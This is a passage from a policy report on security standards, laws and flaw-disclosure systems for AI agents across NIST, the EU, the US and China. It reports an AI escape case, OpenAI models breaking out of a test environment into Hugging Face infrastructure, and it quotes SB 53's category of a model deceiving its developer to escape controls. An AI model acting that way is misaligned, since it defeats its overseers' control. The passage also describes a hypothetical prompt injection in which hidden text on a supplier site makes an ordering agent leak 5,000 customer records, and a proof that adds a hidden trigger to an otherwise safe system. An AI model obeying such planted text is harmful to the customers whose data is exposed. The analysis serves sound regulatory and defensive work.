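NIST began the overlay project with a concept paper on 14 August 2025, under the name COSAiS. It renamed the project COSIS on 20 October 2026 because of the executive order that replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in federal documents. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses, including one for a single agent and one for several agents working together. The overlays will protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so they would not cover flaws outside these three areas, such as a hiring model that marks down applicants from one postcode.

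NIST plans to publish the overlays as a series of reports. NISTIR 8605 will explain the method, and four other volumes will cover predictive AI (8605A), generative AI (8605B), AI developers (8605C) and agents (8605D). Under the January timetable, drafts of the first two reports were due by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in June, and drafts of the others were to follow through 2026 and 2027. NIST hoped to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources.

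The first drafts are now at least five months late. In late October the January outline was still the newest document on the project's web page, and NIST's *News & Updates* page lists no overlay draft up to 2 December. The volume on agents is planned last, so it is unlikely to be final before late 2027.

CAISI, the AI centre within NIST, started a broader programme called the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Through it, the centre supports industry-led standards, promotes American participation in international standards bodies, encourages open protocols that let agents from different makers work together, and funds or conducts research on agent security and identity. The initiative does not yet contain anything for companies to comply with.

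Work on identity is further along. Identity management establishes who is making a request (authentication) and what they may do (authorisation). *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a NIST project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can apply to agents. The candidates include OAuth, which lets a user give one program limited access to another without sharing a password, and the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools.

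The project covers an organisation's own agents. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, a law firm's summary, notes that the project does not aim to manage access for outside agents from untrusted sources, although later versions might. The project could help the company in the example control its email agent, but it would not help an online shop decide whether to accept an order from a stranger's agent.

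NIST staff wrote in an August 2026 blog post that many problems with agent identity have troubled identity systems for decades. This is largely true of the email agent, since shared passwords and excessive permissions were problems long before language models. The white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* likewise finds that today's frameworks can handle simple cases, but it leaves delegated authority as an open problem. If a manager's agent asks a travel company's agent to book a flight, and that agent asks a third to make the payment, the third must be able to determine whose money it may spend and how much. Injected text could also change the request at each handover.

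A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. NIST also published a relevant final guideline for ordinary systems in September. It explains how to protect tokens, the digital passes that programs present in place of passwords, from theft and forgery.

### Other guidance and standards

On 1 May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. The agencies sort the risks into five groups: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour by the agent, failures that spread through connected systems, and difficulty establishing who or what caused an action. They mainly advise starting with low-risk tasks and expanding gradually. They also recommend narrow permissions, a verifiable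 identity for each agent, monitoring, and human approval for actions with serious consequences. The guidance covers agents more directly than any finished standard, but it is advice and has no definite requirements that an auditor could certify against.

The British government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its thirteen principles cover an AI system's life from design to retirement. The code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. One requirement that applies directly to the email agent is that developers and operators must limit an AI system's permissions on other systems to what its function needs, and assess the risk of granting them.

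The government offered the code to ETSI, a European standards body, as the basis for an international standard. ETSI issued a technical specification in April 2025 and then a full European Standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. ETSI kept the code's thirteen principles. The code became a European Standard within about a year, far faster than NIST's overlays are progressing, partly because ETSI started from a finished text and wrote for AI systems in general. EN 304 223 has no separate requirements for agents, and its status as a European Standard does not make it a harmonised standard under EU law.

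ISO and IEC offer the most familiar certificates. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, that is, an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. A certificate shows that an auditor found these in order. The auditor does not examine the organisation's products, so the certificate is not evidence that its agents resist hijacking. ISO/IEC 27090 deals more directly with security and gives guidance on threats to AI systems, but organisations cannot be certified against guidance.

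Much of the material for AI security standards comes from two community projects. OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list begins with goal hijacking, tool misuse, and abuse of identity and privileges. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public knowledge base of case studies and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. In 2025 MITRE added techniques that target agents. Developers can use OWASP's list to decide which risks to consider and ATLAS to plan tests, but neither defines what counts as passing.

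| Document | Issuer | Status | Are agents covered? | Can an auditor test compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 100-2 and its draft successor, SP 2400-102 | NIST | 2025 edition final; successor in draft | Yes, and they are the draft's main subject | No, it is a vocabulary |
| SP 800-53 | NIST | Final, revised in 2025 | Only as one kind of program among many | Yes, with a manual for assessors |
| Control overlays (COSIS) | NIST | Outline for predictive AI only | Planned, in the last volume | Intended |
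| *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* | Five Eyes agencies | Guidance, May 2026 | Yes, entirely | No |
| Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI | UK government | Voluntary code, January 2025 | Through general requirements | In part, through the "shall" clauses |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI | European Standard, announced January 2026 | Through general requirements | In part, through the "shall" clauses |
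| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | Standard, 2023 | Through the organisation's procedures | Yes, but for the organisation, not the agent |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | ISO and IEC | Guidance | Through general advice | No |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP | Community list, December 2025 | Yes, entirely | No |
| ATLAS | MITRE | Public knowledge base, regularly updated | Yes | No, but it helps in planning tests |

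### Would one coordinated standard be better?

Most of these documents recommend or require some form of least privilege. A company that sells an email agent in several countries may therefore have to prove the same thing repeatedly in different formats. A single standard, or at least an agreed table of equivalent requirements, would let the company collect the evidence once. Buyers would benefit too, because few can judge whether a supplier's ISO certificate covers the risks on OWASP's list.

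A common measurement method would be more useful than common wording. A standard could make developers' hijacking figures comparable by specifying the attacks, the number of attempts and the safeguards, and it could require results for both single and repeated attempts. None of the documents in the table does this or sets a maximum attack success rate.

Critics of standards reply that the technology changes too fast for standards to keep up. NIST's overlays support this objection, because the volume on agents will probably appear over two years after the concept paper. Attack success rates in Gray Swan's tests have also fallen so sharply in about a year that any limit a committee had set at the start would probably now be far too lenient for the best models.

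However, this problem affects some requirements much more than others. Least privilege has lasted for half a century because it doesn't depend on how a program works. Separate identities, logs and human approval for dangerous actions should also last. Attack collections and acceptable success rates go out of date quickly, so a standards body could put them in an annex that it updates more often than the main text, which could require developers to use the current version. Waiting for the technology to settle is also risky, since companies are already deploying agents.

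A second objection is that an insecure system can pass a checklist. The American retailer Target is a well-known example from conventional security. Its chief executive said that assessors had certified the company under the payment card industry's standard in September 2013. Within weeks, attackers got in with a refrigeration contractor's login and went on to steal the details of about 40 million payment cards. They moved from the contractor's account to the payment system, which least privilege is supposed to prevent.

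Some researchers argue that the problem is unavoidable in principle for AI. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) includes a theorem that for any finite set of tests, there is a system that passes them all and is catastrophically unsafe on some other input. The proof takes a system that behaves safely on every tested input and adds a hidden trigger that the tests don't include. The theorem is correct but proves little about standards, because the same construction works for ordinary software and doesn't show how often a developer who isn't trying to cheat would end up with such a system.

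Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, makes a more ambitious argument. Vassilev, who works at NIST and is also an author of its taxonomy, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which established that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. The argument concerns a checker, meaning any set of rules that decides which prompts an AI system should block:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make a longer one by adding harmless text to an existing one.
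2. Only finitely many programs have a length of n bits or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. For some forbidden prompts, then, every program that outputs them is longer than n bits.
3. Suppose the checker could verify this fact for some prompt. A search program could then go through all prompts and all possible proofs until it found a verified case, and output that prompt.
4. The search program needs a fixed amount of code plus about log₂ n bits to store the number n. For large n, its total length is less than n bits.
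5. A program shorter than n bits would then have output a prompt that no such program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker cannot verify the fact.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy goes further than the proof. The statement the checker cannot verify is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without verifying that statement. For example, a filter that blocked every prompt would stop every attack, though it would be useless. The experiments by Nasr and others on published defences are better evidence that real filters fail.

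Vassilev advises defenders to keep searching for new adversarial prompts and updating their rules. This advice does not depend on the theorem. In June 2026, NIST (2026) publicised the proof as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating. A standard based on this model should require developers to repeat tests when the AI model changes and when new attacks appear, rather than pass them only once. SP 800-53 already has a continuous monitoring control, which NIST lists as a candidate for the first AI overlay.

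A checklist can be useful without guaranteeing security. The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations on a few basic controls, including limits on user access. The government reports that organisations with these controls make 92 percent fewer cyber insurance claims. Careful organisations are more likely to seek certification, so the controls probably account for only part of the difference. No comparable figures exist for AI agents. Cyber Essentials also works partly by stopping common attacks on known software weaknesses, which have reliable fixes, so the comparison is more encouraging for permissions and logs than for a model's resistance to prompt injection.

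Finally, critics worry that established companies write standards to suit themselves. Company employees do much of the work, because they have the expertise and their employers pay for their time. NIST's new draft taxonomy has five authors, one of whom works at ElevenLabs, an AI voice company. The OpenID Foundation (2026), whose members come from major technology companies, banks and security vendors, replied when NIST asked for advice on agent security. Its widely used login standard, OpenID Connect, is a candidate for NIST's identity project. None of this shows that anyone has distorted a standard, and a group that left these people out would probably write requirements that nobody could implement.

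NIST's outline assumes that an organisation already has a cybersecurity programme and has implemented the whole moderate baseline. A large bank may have done so, but a start-up with ten employees almost certainly hasn't, and it would have to meet hundreds of general requirements before it reached the ones about AI. NIST has said it will revisit the assumption and has asked for alternatives. It also publishes its drafts for free and accepts comments from anyone, although a large company can more easily pay someone to write them. A short set of requirements for agents that a small developer could meet without the full baseline would do more to address this problem.

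## What the law requires, and what has been proposed

Governments have begun to make some of these safeguards compulsory through two separate duties. The first requires companies to secure their systems, whether or not anyone attacks them. The second requires companies to report an attack or a flaw after learning of it, even if their security is excellent.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of October 2024 covers "products with digital elements". These are hardware and software sold in the EU, including any remote processing that the product needs and its maker is responsible for. The Act covers an agent that customers install on a laptop or phone, but may not cover one that runs entirely on a website, which may instead come under NIS2, an EU law on the security of important organisations. The European Commission issued guidance on this boundary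 about six weeks before the first reports under the Act fell due. The guidance contains 67 examples, use cases and flowcharts but is not binding, according to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September* (2026).

The security requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Products must prevent unauthorised access, process only the data they need, keep logs and limit the damage from an incident. Makers must fix vulnerabilities without delay and supply free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. To sell software in the EU, they must also "put in place and enforce a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure" and publish a contact address for reports, but they do not have to pay people who find vulnerabilities. Developers now build agents into browsers and general-purpose smart-home assistants,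 both of which are on a list of important products that face stricter checks.

The act requires products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". How this applies depends on the maker's risk assessment, and a vulnerability counts as exploitable only if an attacker could use it effectively in practical conditions. Without these qualifications, the rule would keep every agent off the market, since contestants hijacked every model in the Gray Swan competition. A maker could argue that a vulnerability is not exploitable if attacks on it very rarely succeed and the agent has strict permissions.

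The reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on sale. It has two triggers. One is an actively exploited vulnerability, which the act defines, as quoted by Brombach (2026), in *CRA Reporting*, as one with "reliable evidence that it has been abused by a malicious actor" without the system owner's permission. The other is a severe incident, which includes anything that harms a product's ability to protect sensitive data, or could do so. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out three steps:

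1. The maker sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware.
2. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it sends a fuller notification with an initial assessment.
3. It sends a final report. For a vulnerability, this is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due one month after the 72-hour notification.

The maker files each report once, on a platform that was running by 14 September, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). Under the act, the report goes to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), normally in the country where the maker takes its security decisions. The report does not go to the public, although Brombach calls it a public report. The maker must tell affected users separately.

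A hijacked agent fits both reporting triggers fairly well. An attacker has exploited a weakness in the product without the owner's permission, and if customer data leaked, the incident is severe even if lawyers dispute whether susceptibility to injected text is a vulnerability. The 14-day deadline for the final report fits less well. The period starts once a mitigating measure, such as a new filter, is available, so it never begins if the maker has nothing to offer. It is also unclear what counts as one vulnerability. A single report might cover years of attacks if the vulnerability is the agent's general susceptibility to injected text, but the authorities could receive thousands of reports if every working attack counts separately.

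The maximum fine for breaking the security or reporting rules is €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The article on fines is not among the parts that apply early, so under the act's timetable the reporting duty starts fifteen months before the EU-wide fines apply.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's security rules cover high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and most agents are neither. Articles 15 and 73 apply to high-risk systems, which are AI systems used for listed purposes, such as screening job applicants or judging creditworthiness, and AI safety components in regulated products such as lifts. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the act presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

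Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour or output. It lists data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, and is broad enough to include prompt injection. It was due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by then need to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use have a separate deadline of 2030.

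A main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. By then the bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to a national authority. According to *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, the provider must generally do so within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days in the gravest cases, such as widespread infringements. The article has applied since 2 August 2026 because the amendment did not postpone it. But the amendment did postpone the article that determines which systems are high-risk,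 so a provider could argue that no system has that status yet and that it has nothing to report until December 2027.

The definition of a serious incident also fits data theft poorly. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), it covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A data leak can qualify only under the last category, which can apply because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU.

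Article 55 already applies in full. Since August 2025 it has required developers of systemic-risk models to test them against attacks, protect them from theft and tampering, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The act sets no deadline for reports beyond "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches such as the theft of a model, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Following the code helps a developer show compliance but, unlike following a harmonised standard, does not create a presumption of compliance. The Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident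 reporting under the EU AI Act*.

Lawyers already disagree about when this duty applies. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. No outsider had hijacked the models, but the case raises the same question of what counts as a serious incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the act required this report but may not require one for future incidents. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the act required even this one. The Commission has since questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

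### How the two EU acts fit together

The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act overlap when a high-risk AI system is also a product with digital elements, such as an installed program that ranks job applicants. Such a product counts as meeting the cybersecurity rules in Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and its declaration of conformity shows the level of protection that Article 15 requires. It must still meet Article 15's separate rules on accuracy and robustness.

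Reporting has no such shortcut. Reports under the Cyber Resilience Act go to ENISA and the national CSIRTs, while reports under Article 73 of the AI Act go to a market surveillance authority. Under the 2026 amendment, a company that makes both a model and the high-risk system built on it, as an AI developer with its own agent might, generally reports to the AI Office instead. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of harmful patterns as one aim of reporting. That aim is harder to achieve when reports are scattered across authorities. The draft does reduce some duplication. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft guidance on Article 73*, the AI Act duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights for certain high-risk systems that already fall under equivalent reporting rules, such as NIS2 or the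 EU's law on digital resilience in finance.

### The United States

The United States has no general law on AI security. California and New York have passed laws on the most powerful models, but they concern catastrophes. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. The term covers four situations:

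- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
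- A model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A hijacked agent that leaks customer records meets none of these conditions, and one that empties a company's bank account would qualify only if the losses were enormous. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to publish their security practices, but this requirement is about protecting unreleased model weights from theft, not users from hostile web pages.

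Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. As amended in 2026, it closely follows California's approach, so it does not cover ordinary hijackings either.

A standard clause in federal defence contracts requires contractors to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovery if it affects protected defence information or the systems that hold it. The clause applies whatever the cause, so contractors would have to report a leak of this information by a hijacked AI agent. They must also follow NIST's controls for this information, including least privilege. The defence authorisation act for 2026 ordered the Department of Defense to write a security policy for its AI systems, covering threats such as prompt injection. It also ordered the department to write a security framework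 for AI that contractors supply. The framework binds contractors only once the department writes it into contracts.

For everyone else, the main federal tool is the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. In 2015, a federal appeals court confirmed in a case against the hotel group Wyndham that poor data security can meet this test. Another court limited the power in 2018, when it threw out an order against the medical laboratory LabMD because the order required reasonable security without specifying what that meant.

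The FTC could use the same power against a company that gave an agent needless access to customer records, or that falsely advertised the agent as immune to prompt injection. But the FTC acts case by case, after the harm has happened. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban, only for violating a later order. The ban also creates no duty to report, although a separate FTC rule gives non-bank financial firms 30 days to report data breaches that affect at least 500 consumers.

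### China's two-day rule

China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products took effect on 1 September 2021. A maker that learns of a vulnerability in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Unlike the EU's reporting duty, this one applies even if nobody has exploited the flaw, so the ministry learns of many flaws before a fix exists. The rules also restrict publishing details of a flaw before it is fixed, and forbid finders from sharing unpublished details with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

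Critics object that the rule gives the Chinese state flaws it can use in attacks. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the ministry shares vulnerability reports with other bodies, some of which work with China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule probably explained part of a rise in Chinese attacks using previously unknown flaws. It inferred this from the timing, since outsiders cannot see which reported flaws were later used in attacks.

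The government has shown that it wants early notice of vulnerabilities. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool, and reported it to the foundation that maintained the tool, as normal disclosure practice recommends. The ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly.

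The table sets out the main AI and product-security duties.

| Law | Who is bound | Trigger | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, security | Makers of products with digital elements | Sale in the EU | Before sale, then throughout support | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover | 11 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | The same makers | Active exploitation or a severe incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, final report | The same, from 11 December 2027 | 11 September 2026 |
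| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Sale or use in the EU | Before sale, then throughout use | €15 million or 3% of turnover | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days, or 10 or 2 in graver cases | Set by national law; up to €15 million or 3% where the AI Office is in charge | 2 August 2026, but the high-risk definition comes later |
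| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of systemic-risk models | Sale in the EU; serious incident | Continuous security; reports without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of turnover | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of the most powerful models | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation, for large developers | 1 January 2026 |
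| RAISE Act (New York) | Large developers of such models | Safety incident | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 |
| US defence contracts | Contractors with protected information | Cyber incident | 72 hours | Loss of contract, liability for false claims | Already in force |
| China's vulnerability rules | Makers of network products | Any vulnerability in their product | 2 days | Fines under the Cybersecurity Law | 1 September 2021 |

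### One leak under all of these laws

Suppose a German furniture retailer uses an agent to compare suppliers and place orders. An Irish software company makes the agent, which runs as a program on the retailer's computers and uses an American developer's model. Suppliers deliver straight to customers, so the agent can read names, addresses and orders. An attacker sets up a supplier website with hidden instructions that make the agent paste 5,000 customer records into the site's enquiry form. The retailer discovers the leak at 9 am on Monday and tells the Irish company at noon on Tuesday.

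The clearest duty comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was not written with AI in mind. Under the GDPR, the retailer is responsible for its customers' data and must report a leak unless the leak is unlikely to put them at risk. This applies whether a thief, a careless employee or a hijacked agent caused the leak.

The Irish company's duty arises under the Cyber Resilience Act, whose deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the problem. The deadlines might never have started if the retailer had said nothing. The act might not apply if the agent ran only on a website.

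The AI Act adds little. Buying furniture is not a high-risk purpose, so Articles 15 and 73 do not apply. The model's developer would have to report under Article 55 only if it knew of the leak and the leak counted as a serious incident, which is doubtful for 5,000 addresses. If the agent screened job applicants instead, its maker would have to meet Article 15 from December 2027 and might have to report a leak under Article 73.

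| Who reports | To whom | Deadline in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | German data protection authority | 9 am on Thursday |
| Retailer | The customers, if the risk to them is high | Without undue delay |
| Agent's maker | Irish CSIRT and ENISA | Noon on Wednesday, then noon on Friday, then a final report |
| Agent's maker | Affected users of the agent | After becoming aware, with no fixed number of hours |
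| Agent's maker, if it sells the agent in China | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Noon on Thursday |
| Model's developer, if this is a serious incident | AI Office | 15 days after learning of the model's role, under the code of practice |

Customers in the United States would depend on state breach laws. California requires companies to notify residents within 30 days, but only if the leak includes kinds of data named in the law, such as a name with a bank account number and its password. Names and delivery addresses alone do not qualify. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FTC's general powers would not require the company to do anything, although the FTC could investigate. An American company with listed shares would also have to tell investors within four business days of deciding that the incident was material.

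These reports may not reach the other companies whose agents run on the same model and could be manipulated by the same page. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require a product's maker to report a vulnerability in a component to whoever makes that component. It is uncertain whether a model that runs on its developer's own servers counts as a component under the Act.

### Bills and proposals

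American bills have mostly tried to build shared systems for reporting AI flaws before imposing duties on companies. Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act in May 2024. It would have required NIST and CISA to adapt the national vulnerability catalogues to AI, created a public database for voluntary reports of AI incidents, and set up a security centre at the National Security Agency with a test bed for researchers. The bill never got a committee vote and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. A narrower House bill, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would have added AI vulnerabilities to NIST's database. It passed the science committee in September 2024 but went no further and also lapsed.

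California came closer to a mandate with SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to secure them, be able to shut them down, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it targeted models by size and cost and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. SB 53 followed a year later with more emphasis on transparency.

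Two bills in the present Congress would impose duties on federal contractors and AI developers. The Federal Contractor Cybersecurity Vulnerability Reduction Act, which the House passed in March 2025, would require many contractors to run a vulnerability disclosure programme, much like those CISA's 2020 directive requires federal agencies to run. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to take part in federal testing before release. Developers that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Either bill would have to be reintroduced if it has not become law by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

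Other proposals would reduce regulation. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an order to challenge state AI laws in court. In November 2025, separately from its AI amendments, the European Commission proposed letting companies report incidents under several laws through a single ENISA portal. It also proposed extending the GDPR deadline for reporting data breaches to authorities from 72 to 96 hours, and requiring those reports only for breaches likely to put people at high risk.

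### Should security be compulsory?

The main economic argument for mandates is that companies underinvest in security when other people bear the losses. Suppose a filter costs an agent's maker €100,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a serious leak from 10 to 4 percent. If a leak would cost the maker €1 million, the filter saves it €60,000 a year on average, so the maker is better off not buying it. Now suppose the leak would also cost the retailer's customers €2 million, though they never chose the agent and could not have refused it. The filter then saves €180,000 a year in total, so society would be better off with it.

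Making developers liable for their customers' losses could solve this without detailed rules, but victims often cannot prove which leak exposed their data, and a start-up may not have the money to compensate them. Market pressure is also weak when buyers cannot tell which agents are vulnerable. This problem is at least as bad for agents as for ordinary software, because developers still publish prompt injection results in forms that are hard to compare.

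There is some evidence that reporting duties change behaviour. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared American states as they adopted breach-notification laws, and estimated in 2011 that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent. That is a modest effect from a fairly cheap rule, and reports that only authorities see may not have the same effect.

Opponents of mandates point to their cost. Before proposing the Cyber Resilience Act, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost up to about €29 billion, while avoided losses from incidents would be €180 billion to €290 billion a year. The estimated benefits far exceed the cost, but the estimate comes from the act's own proponent, and the benefits depend on how many attacks the requirements prevent. The burden is also heavier for small companies, which may have to take their only engineer off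 the repair to file a report within 24 hours, while large companies already have staff who can do it. The act partly addresses this by exempting small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

The AI Act's postponed dates support the objection that lawmakers can act too early. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the delay postponed the act's excessive demands without changing them. Supporters of mandatory rules can reply that the Cyber Resilience Act takes a better approach by starting with reporting duties, because companies can report an attack without a technical standard for preventing it. Lawmakers could also require disclosure programmes or limits on an agent's permissions now, but a legal maximum for attack success rates would have to wait for an agreed test.

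One objection specifically to reporting duties is that they would give governments a stockpile of unfixed flaws, which is valuable to the agencies that hold it and to anyone who steals it. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and built an attack called EternalBlue to exploit it. Someone stole the attack and published it in April 2017, and a month later criminals used it in WannaCry, which disabled computers around the world, including in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

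When the Cyber Resilience Act was still a draft, more than fifty security specialists warned in an open letter that its 24-hour reporting rule would give dozens of government agencies access to unfixed vulnerabilities. The final act addresses some of these concerns. The rule covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and the early warning does not require technical details. A CSIRT may delay sharing a report with its counterparts in other countries for as long as strictly necessary, for example during a coordinated disclosure. In rarer cases, such as when wider sharing would create an imminent high risk, even ENISA receives only general information at first. The signatories had also asked for a ban on governments using the reports for spying, but the act does not expressly include one.

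AI could increase this risk, because a prompt injection may have no complete fix and may work on several developers' models. A stored attack could then stay useful for longer than a software bug. But developers replace models often, and an attack that worked once may fail on the next attempt, so a collection of attacks would become less useful unless someone kept testing and updating it. The Commission must report by 11 September 2028 on how well the EU platform works and how the power to delay reports affects it.

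## Reporting a flaw and reaching everyone affected

Jay Satiro, who found the curl bug, had to report it to only one project. A researcher who finds a web page that can hijack agents from ten developers has to tell ten companies, each with its own form and rules about what it accepts. Since 2024, researchers have been rebuilding the disclosure process to address this problem. They first widened what people can report, then built software meant to send one report to everyone affected.

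### From vulnerabilities to flaws

In 2024, Cattell and colleagues proposed a process called coordinated flaw disclosure. The CVE programme's definition of a vulnerability covers only security failures, so it leaves out many serious complaints about AI, for example that a hiring model marks down applicants from one postcode. Cattell and colleagues therefore replaced "vulnerability" with "flaw", which they defined as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope.

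Someone first has to state a model's intent and scope. Many developers already publish model cards, which are short descriptions of a model and its uses. Cattell and colleagues want each card to cover what the model is for, what it is not for and its known limits, so that a finder and a developer can compare the model's behaviour with the card. If the developer states in the card that the hiring model treats equally qualified applicants alike wherever they live, statistics showing otherwise are evidence of a flaw. Without that statement, the developer can reply that the model works as designed.

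A developer could exploit this by writing a narrow card. The proposal would therefore expand the scope to include common uses the developer did not foresee, and an independent panel would settle disputes. Automated checks would help reproduce reported problems.

Hundreds of testers tried much of this at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2024, on a model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit developer. They received detailed model cards and wrote reports backed by statistics, and an independent panel ruled on disputes, according to *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a reporting system that draws on the trial. The process worked with a developer that had agreed to it, but companies that have not agreed have no obligation to accept a panel's ruling, and no law gives such panels any authority.

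### The call for a coordination centre

In 2025, Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and HackerOne, published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They recommended borrowing three practices from software security. People who find flaws should submit proper reports, developers should run disclosure programmes that can coordinate responses to flaws affecting many systems, and developers should give good-faith researchers a safe harbour.

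*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, describes a standard report that identifies the system, records when the problem occurred, explains how to reproduce it and names the policy it breaks. If the flaw is in a model's output, the report should also state how often the bad output appears. Knowing the frequency would help with prompt injection, where one success may be a fluke. Longpre and Appel also want disclosure programmes to accept safety problems as well as security bugs, and to let finders stay anonymous while they discuss a repair with the developer.

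They also proposed a new body, the AI Disclosure Coordination Center. Companies often build general-purpose models into products without telling the public, so no finder can list everyone who needs to know about a transferable flaw. The centre would pass each report to the affected developers, app makers, training data suppliers, government agencies and model hubs, where people download models. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the delay and handle requests to extend it.

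### Twelve ways to report a flaw

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that three let people report anonymously, nine have a route to publication and eight have some process for sharing reports with other organisations. Their reporting forms have between 7 and 53 fields.

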